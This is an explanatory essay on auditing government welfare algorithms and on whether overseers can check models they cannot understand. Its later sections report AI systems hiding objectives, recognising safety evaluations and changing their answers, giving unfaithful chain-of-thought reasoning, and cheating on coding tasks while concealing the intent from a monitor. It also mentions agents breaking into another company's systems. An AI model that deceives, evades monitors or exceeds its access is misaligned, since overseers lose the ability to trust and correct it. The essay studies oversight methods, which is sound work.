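These totals include only innocent claimants, because nobody else can be wrongly flagged. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of innocent claimants, a simple random sample would need about 35,400 innocent claimants to include 1,770 from the minority. The auditor can avoid this by sampling the minority separately, if the agency records who belongs to it. Testing many characteristics makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs ten independent tests on a perfectly fair system has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

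Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a system is fair, a shortage of data helps the agency. With only 200 cases in each group, an auditor would detect a difference between rates of 10 and 13 per cent about 15 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the agency could truthfully report that the audit had found no significant bias. If the agency instead had to show that any difference was below a stated limit, a shortage of data would make this harder, so the agency would have a reason to collect more.

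### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud model that would pass such tests. The model, Smart Check, labelled each new welfare application as worth investigating or not. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch public register, describes a model that used 15 data points, including some on housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. One employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, another would investigate it, and a third, from a different department, would decide.

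*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, a French version of Braun, Geiger and Guo's MIT Technology Review article, describes the city's approach. The designers left out nationality, age and gender, as well as obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what had raised a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and hired the consultancy Deloitte to review it.

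The city was also unusually open. When a reporter requested the code and documents in 2023, officials disclosed everything at once and offered a meeting, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Similar requests elsewhere had taken months or years. Even so, the council that represents the city's benefit recipients opposed the project, as did Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had advised the city informally for almost two years.

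In its first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, although it did not use their nationality. The engineers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 1,000 past investigations found a problem with 100 of 200 migrants and 240 of 800 other people, or 50 and 30 per cent. A common version of the method would count each migrant with a problem as 0.68 of a case and each migrant without one as 1.32. For the others, the weights would be about 1.13 and 0.94. Both groups would then have a weighted problem rate of 34 per cent, so the model would be less likely to associate signs of a migrant background with fraud.

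In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly the same rate. The city also reported that the model treated people more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic. From April to July 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. In its own analysis, Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city's documents had not mentioned.

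The pilot was too small to show how large these biases were. Even with two groups of 800 innocent applicants, a test would have detected a difference between rates of 10 and 13 per cent only 47 per cent of the time, so some of the reversal may have been chance. Some may also have come from differences between new applicants and people the city had previously investigated, because reweighting balances only the training records.

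Members of the team wanted to keep testing for about a year. They conceded that they could not rule out that the model discriminated. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had stopped the pilot. The project had cost about half a million euros.

The tests worked as intended, because the city found the problem on a small scale and stopped the model. But caseworkers then went back to choosing whom to investigate, and by the city's own analysis they had treated people less equally than the model did in testing. The pilot was too short to compare staff and model under live conditions, so it is unclear whether applicants are now better off.

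### Britain's benefits department

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used fraud models for years and disclosed much less about them. One of its systems flagged housing benefit claims as high risk over three years, and official figures reported in 2024 showed that about two thirds of those claims were legitimate. More than 200,000 households were therefore reviewed unnecessarily.

Another model flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's internal fairness analysis of this model, which showed significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department withheld which groups the model flagged too often, saying fraudsters could exploit that information. It had not tested for bias by race or sex. It still saw no immediate concern about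 discrimination, partly because an official makes the final decision. This is weak reassurance because the official sees only one claim at a time.

In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to choose Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of the criteria will stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Officials will still decide every case. The department credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

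The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. That figure describes the review programme and does not show how well the new model chooses claims to review. To measure that, the department would also have to review some claims chosen at random. If random reviews found errors in 15 per cent of cases and the model's choices in 21 per cent, about 640 reviews of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The department could publish that comparison, and the rates for each group, without revealing the criteria.

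### Idaho and Arkansas

A lawsuit can force an agency to disclose information that an auditor could only request. Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many people's budgets fell sharply although their needs had not changed. When they asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*), and the state had to hand over the formula.

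The plaintiffs' experts could then see how the state had built the formula. Officials had started from historical records and thrown out about two thirds of them because of errors and missing information. The state's own tests had shown uneven results across Idaho, but officials had not acted on them. In 2016 a federal judge ruled for a class of about 4,000 people. He found that the formula produced arbitrary results, which breached their constitutional right to due process, and that the notices gave people too little information to contest a cut. He ordered the state to repair the formula, test it regularly and explain its reductions. In a settlement the following year, the state agreed to build a replacement.

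In 2016, Arkansas began using software to set the hours of home care for disabled people, which nurses had previously set using their own judgement. The software sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and others whose hours fell sued the state with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. The state had to explain the algorithm, and one of its designers testified.

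This exposed mistakes that no caseworker had caught. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher reported that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

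In 2017 a judge temporarily barred the state from applying the algorithm to the plaintiffs, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2018 the judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. He did not need to decide whether the algorithm measured people's needs well. The state moved to a different assessment system in 2019. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and Kevin De Liban, who represented the plaintiffs, recommend that agencies consult recipients on whether to adopt an algorithm at all (2025).

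In both states, people who already received care noticed that it had shrunk. First-time applicants have no earlier budget to compare with, so the same error in their case might never lead to a lawsuit.

### The South African grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations of April 2022 restricted applications to the internet and in many cases treated the results of automated checks as final. The software looked up applicants in government databases and examined their bank accounts. It excluded anyone who appeared to have an income above 624 rand a month, and a loan or money received on someone else's behalf could count as income. The number of recipients fell from 16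 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million people.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations in court in 2023. They relied heavily on the published rules and official figures, so the case depended less on access to software than the American cases had. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports their claim that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33 per cent, while the agency rejected 99 per cent of appeals.

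Those two figures are hard to reconcile with a working appeal process. If a third of exclusions were wrong and the people who appealed were typical, about 330 of every 1,000 appeals should have succeeded, but only 10 did. The applicants supplied both figures, and people who appeal may not be typical. But an appeal decided using the same databases will usually repeat their errors, and this one was also available only online.

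On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those on bank and database checks. He also found that the online-only procedure had an "ulterior purpose". Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes his conclusion that officials had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to keep out people who qualified. An audit of the software's accuracy would probably not have revealed this, because the fault lay in the government's purpose for the procedure. Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

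The government appealed, and at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges questioned whether online applications unfairly shut out people without phones or internet access, and whether the government's kiosks were enough to help them. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not delivered its judgment by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). By then, 22 months after the campaigners won, the people they represented had not received the remedy.

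### The right to an explanation

A person who wants to challenge a result needs to know how the system reached it. The EU's data protection law entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk.

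The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by saying how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. National law cannot rule out disclosure in advance.

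For the aged care tool, such an explanation might be that a functional independence score of 24 instead of 25 would have put the person in class 6. That would help someone who thinks the assessor recorded a wrong answer. Because it covers only one person's case, it would not show whether 24 is the right cutoff or whether the software treats a whole group badly. Explanations of complex models can also mislead. Casper and colleagues warn that methods based on queries alone often fail to identify which inputs caused a result.

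### What complaints leave out

Complaints, like the Australian requests for review, can show that a kind of fault exists but not how common it is. Suppose a system makes 50,000 decisions in each of two regions and gets 5 per cent wrong in both, affecting 2,500 people in each region. In the region with a legal aid office, 10 per cent of those people complain, and in the other 1 per cent do. The agency receives 250 justified complaints from the first region and 25 from the second, and might wrongly conclude that the system makes very few errors in the second.

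The people with the most at stake may be the least able to complain. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports campaigners' estimate that about 14 per cent of those eligible for the South African grant lack internet access, so they could neither apply nor appeal. Others may not expect complaining to help. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study in which offering benefit recipients a right to appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

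A successful appeal may change nothing for anyone else. During Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal member ruled as early as 2017 that debts based on averaged income had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, so no higher tribunal or court settled the question, and the agency kept sending debt notices to other people. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing successful appeals, searching its records for similar cases, and testing the rule behind each overturned decision.

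### Who controls the auditor

An auditor's findings may depend on how much access the audited organisation allows. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical outside investigator of an AI failure as a regulator or response team that can see only inputs and outputs unless the model's owner cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators who then examined the agents had more access than is typical, but on restrictive terms. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

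Auditors can also depend on the organisations that pay them. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, who are hired by the organisation they audit, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, who are not. An external auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The EU's law on large online platforms partly addresses this by barring a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A government could go further by having an audit office choose and pay the auditor. It could also give auditors a legal right to data, because even independent auditors need evidence to examine. More evidence does not guarantee a better report, however. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, found that AI-written audits could sound plausible while citing irrelevant evidence from inside a model.

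Critics also object that audits lend legitimacy to systems that should not exist. An organisation can choose a narrow standard, meet it, and present the result as general approval. New York City, for example, requires automated hiring tools to undergo a yearly bias audit, which compares how they treat different groups. A tool that chose applicants at random would probably pass. The Australian Ombudsman avoided this kind of misunderstanding by stating what his aged care investigation had not tested.

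Amsterdam is partly a counterexample, because its tests led the city to abandon the model. But the city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists the advantages the city claimed before the pilot, including more equal treatment and better selection than staff could achieve. The entry marks the model as out of use but includes none of the pilot's results. Residents can learn from the register that the model passed its bias tests, but they have to read the journalists' account to find out what happened next.

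## Whether overseers can check a model they do not understand

Amsterdam's team could test its fraud model because the model added up only 15 inputs and investigators later found out whether flagged applications were in order. A model that planned welfare spending for a whole country might have neither advantage. Sceptics therefore argue that people could have full formal authority over such a model and still be unable to correct it.

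### The objection and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. To correct a system, overseers must know when it is wrong.
2. To know that, they must either understand how the model reaches its results or measure the outcomes independently.
3. They cannot understand a sufficiently complex welfare model.
4. They cannot measure its outcomes independently either, because people do not agree on a measure of welfare and nobody observes what would have happened under the option not taken.

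If all four are true, overseers cannot correct the model. They could still shut it down or cap its spending, but if they could not tell good allocations from bad ones, they would have no basis for choosing a replacement.

People can find some faults in a model without understanding it or waiting for outcomes, so the second premise is too strong. Britain's liver score predicted that a patient would live longer without a transplant if doctors added cancer to the record. People could see that something was wrong without knowing the patient's true life expectancy. A tester could also give a home care model pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as whether the person has just lost their carer, and look for pairs in which the person with the greater need gets less help. But a consistent model can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong, for example by giving everybody half the help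 they need.

### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Rost distinguishes a model's opacity from its incomprehensibility, which would remain even with full access. The claim that people cannot understand a complex model conflates the two. In Rost's example, a judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because the judge and the reader think in the same kind of way.

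Disclosure remedies only some kinds of opacity. In his companion paper, Rost finds that it works well against trade secrets. It helps somewhat when a regulator has too many systems to review, or when technical committees turn a legal term such as "fairness" into engineering standards. It fails when no method exists to verify what the regulator wants to know, when the system behaves differently because it recognises a test, and when the organisation being evaluated designs the evaluation and interprets the results.

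Most of the faults in the welfare and allocation systems described so far were understandable but hidden. Once Idaho had to hand over its formula, the plaintiffs' experts could explain what was wrong with it. Large neural networks are harder to check because current methods can identify individual features inside a network but do not explain its decisions. Rost grants that if better tools could explain these decisions, the apparent incomprehensibility would turn out to be an engineering problem.

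He expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways people can understand. This does not quite follow. A mathematician can often understand a proof they could never have found, so a system might make discoveries by methods nobody can understand and still justify some of them in terms people can check. How much of welfare policy can be justified this way is a separate question.

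### Outcomes and the regress of metrics

Overseers who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still check its results, but the check is only as good as the measure they use. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), models used mobile phone and satellite data to predict an index of deprivation based on household assets. They recovered 83 per cent of the poorest quarter of areas by that index, but the index itself identified only 17 of the 25 administrative divisions that a measure of consumption poverty selected. According to the paper, these figures cannot be combined into one accuracy rate, because they concern different areas and cut-offs. Even so, an overseer who checked a map only against the asset index could approve it and miss communities that struggle to buy food.

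Rost describes a regress that makes the problem worse for very capable systems. People need good metrics to judge a system by its outcomes. To judge whether a metric captures what they value, they need to understand how the two are related, and only the system may understand this well enough. A capable system could also predict how people will judge it and influence the figures. For example, if a government judged the system by an annual hunger survey, the system could concentrate food aid in the weeks before the interviews.

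The regress is less troubling where people can recognise the outcome without superhuman ability, such as a patient dying on the waiting list or a family losing its home. The regress is more serious when one figure combines many effects over several decades, because few people could say whether that figure reflects what they care about. Rost suggests limiting such an agent to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

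Overseers can sometimes identify a mistake without agreeing on a measure. Suppose one programme raises an income of 10,000 by 1,000, and another with the same cost raises an income of 20,000 by 900. The first is better whether or not gains to the poor are given extra weight. People who disagree about that weight can still agree that a model which chose the second programme made a mistake, unless that programme has some other advantage. Often, though, the ranking depends on the weight, and then no measurement can settle which programme is better.

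### Checking a plan without trusting the planner

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works.

Some allocation problems have the same feature. Suppose an agency has 4 units of funds for two programmes. Programme X produces a benefit of 3 per unit but can absorb at most 3 units, and programme Y produces 2 per unit. A planning system recommends *X* = 3 and *Y* = 1, for a total benefit of 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. An overseer can prove that no plan does better:

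1. The budget requires that *X* + *Y* ≤ 4. Doubling both sides gives 2*X* + 2*Y* ≤ 8.
2. The limit on programme X requires that *X* ≤ 3.
3. Adding the two gives 3*X* + 2*Y* ≤ 11, and the left side is the total benefit.

To check the plan, the overseer needs only the plan itself, the limits and the two multipliers, which are 2 for the budget and 1 for the limit on X. This is true whether the plan came from a spreadsheet, a neural network or a dishonest contractor. The method also works for thousands of programmes. Suitable multipliers exist whenever benefits and limits are linear and a best plan exists, a result called strong duality. The multipliers also give the value of relaxing each limit. Here, another unit of budget would add 2 to the total, and room for another unit of X within the same budget would add 1.

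The proof is weaker when each programme must be funded in full or not at all. Suppose three clinics would each cost 2 units and produce a benefit of 2, and the budget is 3. The agency can afford only one clinic, for a benefit of 2, but multipliers of this kind prove only that no plan's benefit exceeds 3. Longer proofs can lower that limit to the true maximum, though some are so long that only another computer program can check them.

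A more important weakness is that the proof assumes the benefit figures are correct, so its arithmetic can be right even when the figures are wrong. If programme Y actually produced 4 per unit, the best plan would spend everything on Y for a benefit of 16, while the recommended plan would yield 13. Checking is also easier than doing for nuclear inspectors, who, Rost notes, can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect. But an overseer checking a welfare estimate has nothing as concrete to count.

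### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

People affected by a secret or complicated rule may also want to know that the agency applied it to everybody. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose ways to prove this without publishing the rule. Their basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. Before deciding any cases, the agency combines the file containing its rule with a secret key and computes a short code from them.
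2. It publishes the code in a dated public record. The code reveals nothing about the rule.
3. It makes similar commitments to each person's data and result.
4. If a court later orders the agency to produce the file and the key, the court can check them against the code. If the agency has altered even one threshold, the check fails.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency show the public that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result, without revealing any of the three. The agency can also prove selected facts about the rule, such as that changing a person's recorded gender would not have changed their result. For decisions that involve chance, such as the US diversity visa lottery, Kroll and colleagues describe ways to prevent interested parties from controlling the random draw.

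These methods can work for a neural network as well as for a table of points, because nobody has to understand the rule to confirm that it stayed the same. They could help audit the British fraud models whose criteria officials keep confidential. An auditor who saw the criteria in private could check whether the department applied them to real claims or had shown the auditor a cleaned-up version.

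The proofs can be slow to compute, and a model that learns from each decision needs a new commitment every time it changes. If an agency loses or destroys its key, overseers would know that something was wrong but not what it was.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the agency followed its own rule. Under Robodebt, a commitment could have confirmed that the government averaged everyone's income in the same way, but the debts would still have been unlawful. It also would not have shown that the income records were accurate. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim (2017) makes a related criticism of Kroll and colleagues. She argues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical tools cannot guarantee an unbiased result.

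### Replacing the complex model with a simpler one

An agency may be able to avoid the problem by using a model that people can understand. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that complex models often have no real advantage when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Her main example is COMPAS, a sentencing tool that uses more than 130 factors. She reports that three rules are equally accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

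A reader can quickly understand this list and dispute it, for example because it treats young men differently from young women. It also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they enter each factor wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three factors.

Rudin also warns against keeping the complex model and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matches the original model's predictions 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and nobody knows which cases those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the predictions can mislead overseers about the reasons for them. A model that uses age and criminal history may give results that correlate with race, so an explanatory model could attribute a prediction to race although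 the original never used it.

Several studies of poverty and social outcomes support her view. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used earlier survey answers to predict outcomes such as evictions, layoffs and school grades. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), machine learning did about as well overall as simple benchmarks built from a few well-chosen variables. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) compares linear regression with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, in nine African countries. Regression explained more of the variation in five of the nine, and ranked households more accurately in all of them. XGBoost's biggest advantage was in Tanzania, where it explained 46.9 per cent of the variation, compared with 45.1 per cent for regression.

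In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied how to find the German jobseekers most at risk of long-term unemployment. A four-level decision tree found 1 to 8 per cent fewer of these jobseekers than a far more complex model did.

A mathematical model shows why a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable. It assumes that outcomes and prediction errors are normally distributed. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population.

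| Model | Variation explained | Share of population screened | Share of worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 25% | 20% | 44% |
| Simple | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| Simple | 20% | 25% | 48% |

The agency would find more people with the simple model than with the complex one if it could also afford to interview another 5 per cent of the population. Whether that is better value depends on how much the extra interviews cost compared with the complex model.

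Simple models do not always perform as well as complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven benchmark datasets, using a score with a maximum of 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple method, scored 0.782 and XGBoost, a more complex one, scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, although a decision tree reached 0.932. The paper's own method, a neural network designed for interpretability, scored 0.955 there, but its developers have an interest in that comparison. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biomedical and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models had only a limited advantage in accuracy.

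An agency also can't easily tell in advance which simple model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting quantities. But the methods had no stable ranking when sorting cases into two classes, as a fraud model does, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best.

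Models that look simple may also be hard to interpret. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) describes how, in additive models, the type that Amsterdam largely relied on, different sets of contributions from the inputs can produce the same predictions. If two inputs *a* and *b* always have the same value, 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b* give identical results, but an overseer who reads the first formula will think *a* matters more, and one who reads the second will think *b* does.

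The mixed evidence supports requiring the agency to prove that it needs the complex model. The agency could first fit several simple models and publish the difference in accuracy between them and the complex one, so that the legislature can decide whether any gain in accuracy justifies using a model that is harder to understand.

### Judging a system by its track record

People already rely on doctors and central bankers whose reasoning they cannot fully follow, partly because they can see the results. Rost finds some support for extending this reliance to machines in the work of the philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record independently.

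A system's ordinary records show only what happened under the options it chose. Suppose job training would raise employment from 30 to 35 per cent in group A and from 60 to 80 per cent in group B. A system that trains the people at greatest risk of unemployment will choose group A. Its records will show 35 per cent of group A in work after training and 60 per cent of group B in work without it. Overseers cannot tell from these records that training would have raised employment four times as much in group B.

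*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares selecting people by risk with selecting them by how much they would gain. In simulations with very accurate estimates of the gain, selecting by gain did much better, even if the estimates were biased. Sharma and Wilder caution that agencies would need better data and training methods than they commonly have to achieve this. An agency might also choose group A on principle, because its members are worse off, but it should know how much total benefit it would give up by doing so.

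Randomisation lets overseers estimate what would have happened to a group under the other decision, although never to one person. If there are too few training places, an agency can fill some of them by lottery within each group and compare the people who win a place with those who don't. Detecting the rise from 30 to 35 per cent in group A would take about 1,370 people in each arm, with the usual 80 per cent power. To test the system itself without anyone having to understand the model, the agency could randomly assign new cases to the model or to the existing procedure and compare the results a year later.

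The method has limits even when a lottery is fair and legal. A trial of the British liver score would need well over five years to settle the dispute about young patients. A new version of a model has no record of its own at first. Good results in ordinary years are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a pandemic or a financial crisis, and rare disasters may not appear in the record. If a system runs for ten years without a disaster, overseers can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 26 per cent.

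Rost describes two further difficulties with more capable systems. If a system changes the whole economy, no comparable population remains outside its influence. If it can predict how overseers will measure its success, it can score well on that measure without benefiting the people it is meant to serve. Randomisation helps with the first problem only while part of the country still makes its decisions without the system.

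### Using AI systems to check AI systems

Overseers could also get help from other AI systems. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Suppose one system defends sending 40 per cent of a care budget to the north because need is rising faster there. Its opponent replies that the whole rise comes from one district that changed its assessment form. The judge then only has to look up when the form changed, rather than evaluate the entire budget.

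In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories they cannot read. The debaters could quote from the text. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help. Debate suited this task because a quotation settles many disputes about a story. Debaters would have no such text to quote when arguing about a forecast of welfare in 2050.

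In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views, after reading either a debate or the arguments of a single AI adviser. They were about 10 per cent more accurate with the debate. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for those who were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

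Debate seems to become less reliable as the gap in ability widens. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games, either as the overseer or as the system being overseen. They rated ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for a game of social deception, 10.0 per cent for finding a hidden flaw in code, and 9.4 per cent for a war game. These are extrapolations from simplified games, but they give no reason to assume a weak overseer with a good procedure can supervise a much stronger system.

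In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams of people to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the team that could only query the model did not. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that attempted the same kind of task. It identified the hidden goal in 13 per cent of its investigations, or 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel attempts.

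*AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models did not reveal when asked. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the auditing agent. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In all of these studies, somebody could grade the auditor because they knew the right answer, but nobody can do this when a government audits a real welfare model. An auditor that does well in such tests may do much worse on unfamiliar faults, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did.

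An AI helper may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Developers train many models on overlapping data with similar methods, and sometimes train one on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time.

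Suppose a system makes 5,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, and a helper catches 80 per cent of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, it catches 4,000 and 1,000 remain. If the helper and the system share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the helper catches 2,000 and 3,000 remain. They might share a blind spot because, for example, both learned from benefit records that leave out everyone who was too ill to apply.

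Using helpers from different developers, trained on different data, should reduce the overlap but may not remove it. The agency can also plant known errors and count how many the helper finds, but this only measures how well it finds the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Capable models may also recognise such a test. Rost cites evidence that frontier models detect safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their answers accordingly.

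### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out what determined the answer, though an official might take it as the explanation the law requires.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. A welfare model with the same flaw could be influenced by an applicant's name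 or postcode while its written reasoning mentions only mobility and income.

A model's written reasoning is still useful for catching some kinds of misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that sometimes cheated on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating they studied when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then trained the coding model to avoid reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning.

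The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but may need written steps to work out a complicated way to cheat. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. A model's stated reasons are therefore better evidence about elaborate plans than about a slight bias in a routine decision, and a benefit claimant is more likely to face the slight bias.

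Overseers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If a model's explanation attributes an increase in someone's funding to two recent falls, a tester can remove the falls from the case record and run the model again. If the funding stays the same, the falls were not necessary to the result. If the funding drops, the falls had some influence, although a factor missing from the explanation may have had more.

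### What each method can and cannot check

Together, these methods greatly weaken the objection for systems that make many similar decisions with outcomes people can recognise within a few years. The objection remains strong when a system makes a few very large decisions whose effects take decades to appear, because overseers have little to randomise and few past results to judge. It also remains strong when the overseers' only source of information is the system itself or a helper that shares its errors.

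| Method | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality proof | That no allowed plan scores higher on the stated figures | Whether the benefit figures and limits are right |
| Cryptographic commitment | That the agency applied one fixed rule to everyone | Whether the rule is lawful or good, and whether the data are true |
| Simpler model | Which inputs and rules produce a result, provided the model is simple enough | Whether the rules suit the people they cover, or what the model leaves out |
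| Track record with randomised comparison | Average effects on outcomes that people can measure | Rare disasters, distant effects, the effect on one person, and whether the measure is the right one |
| Debate and automated auditing | Particular claims and faults that a judge can confirm once someone points them out | Errors that the helper shares, or that neither judge nor helper can recognise |
| Stated reasons | Some elaborate misconduct, and reasons that a tester can confirm by changing the facts | Influences that the model does not write down |
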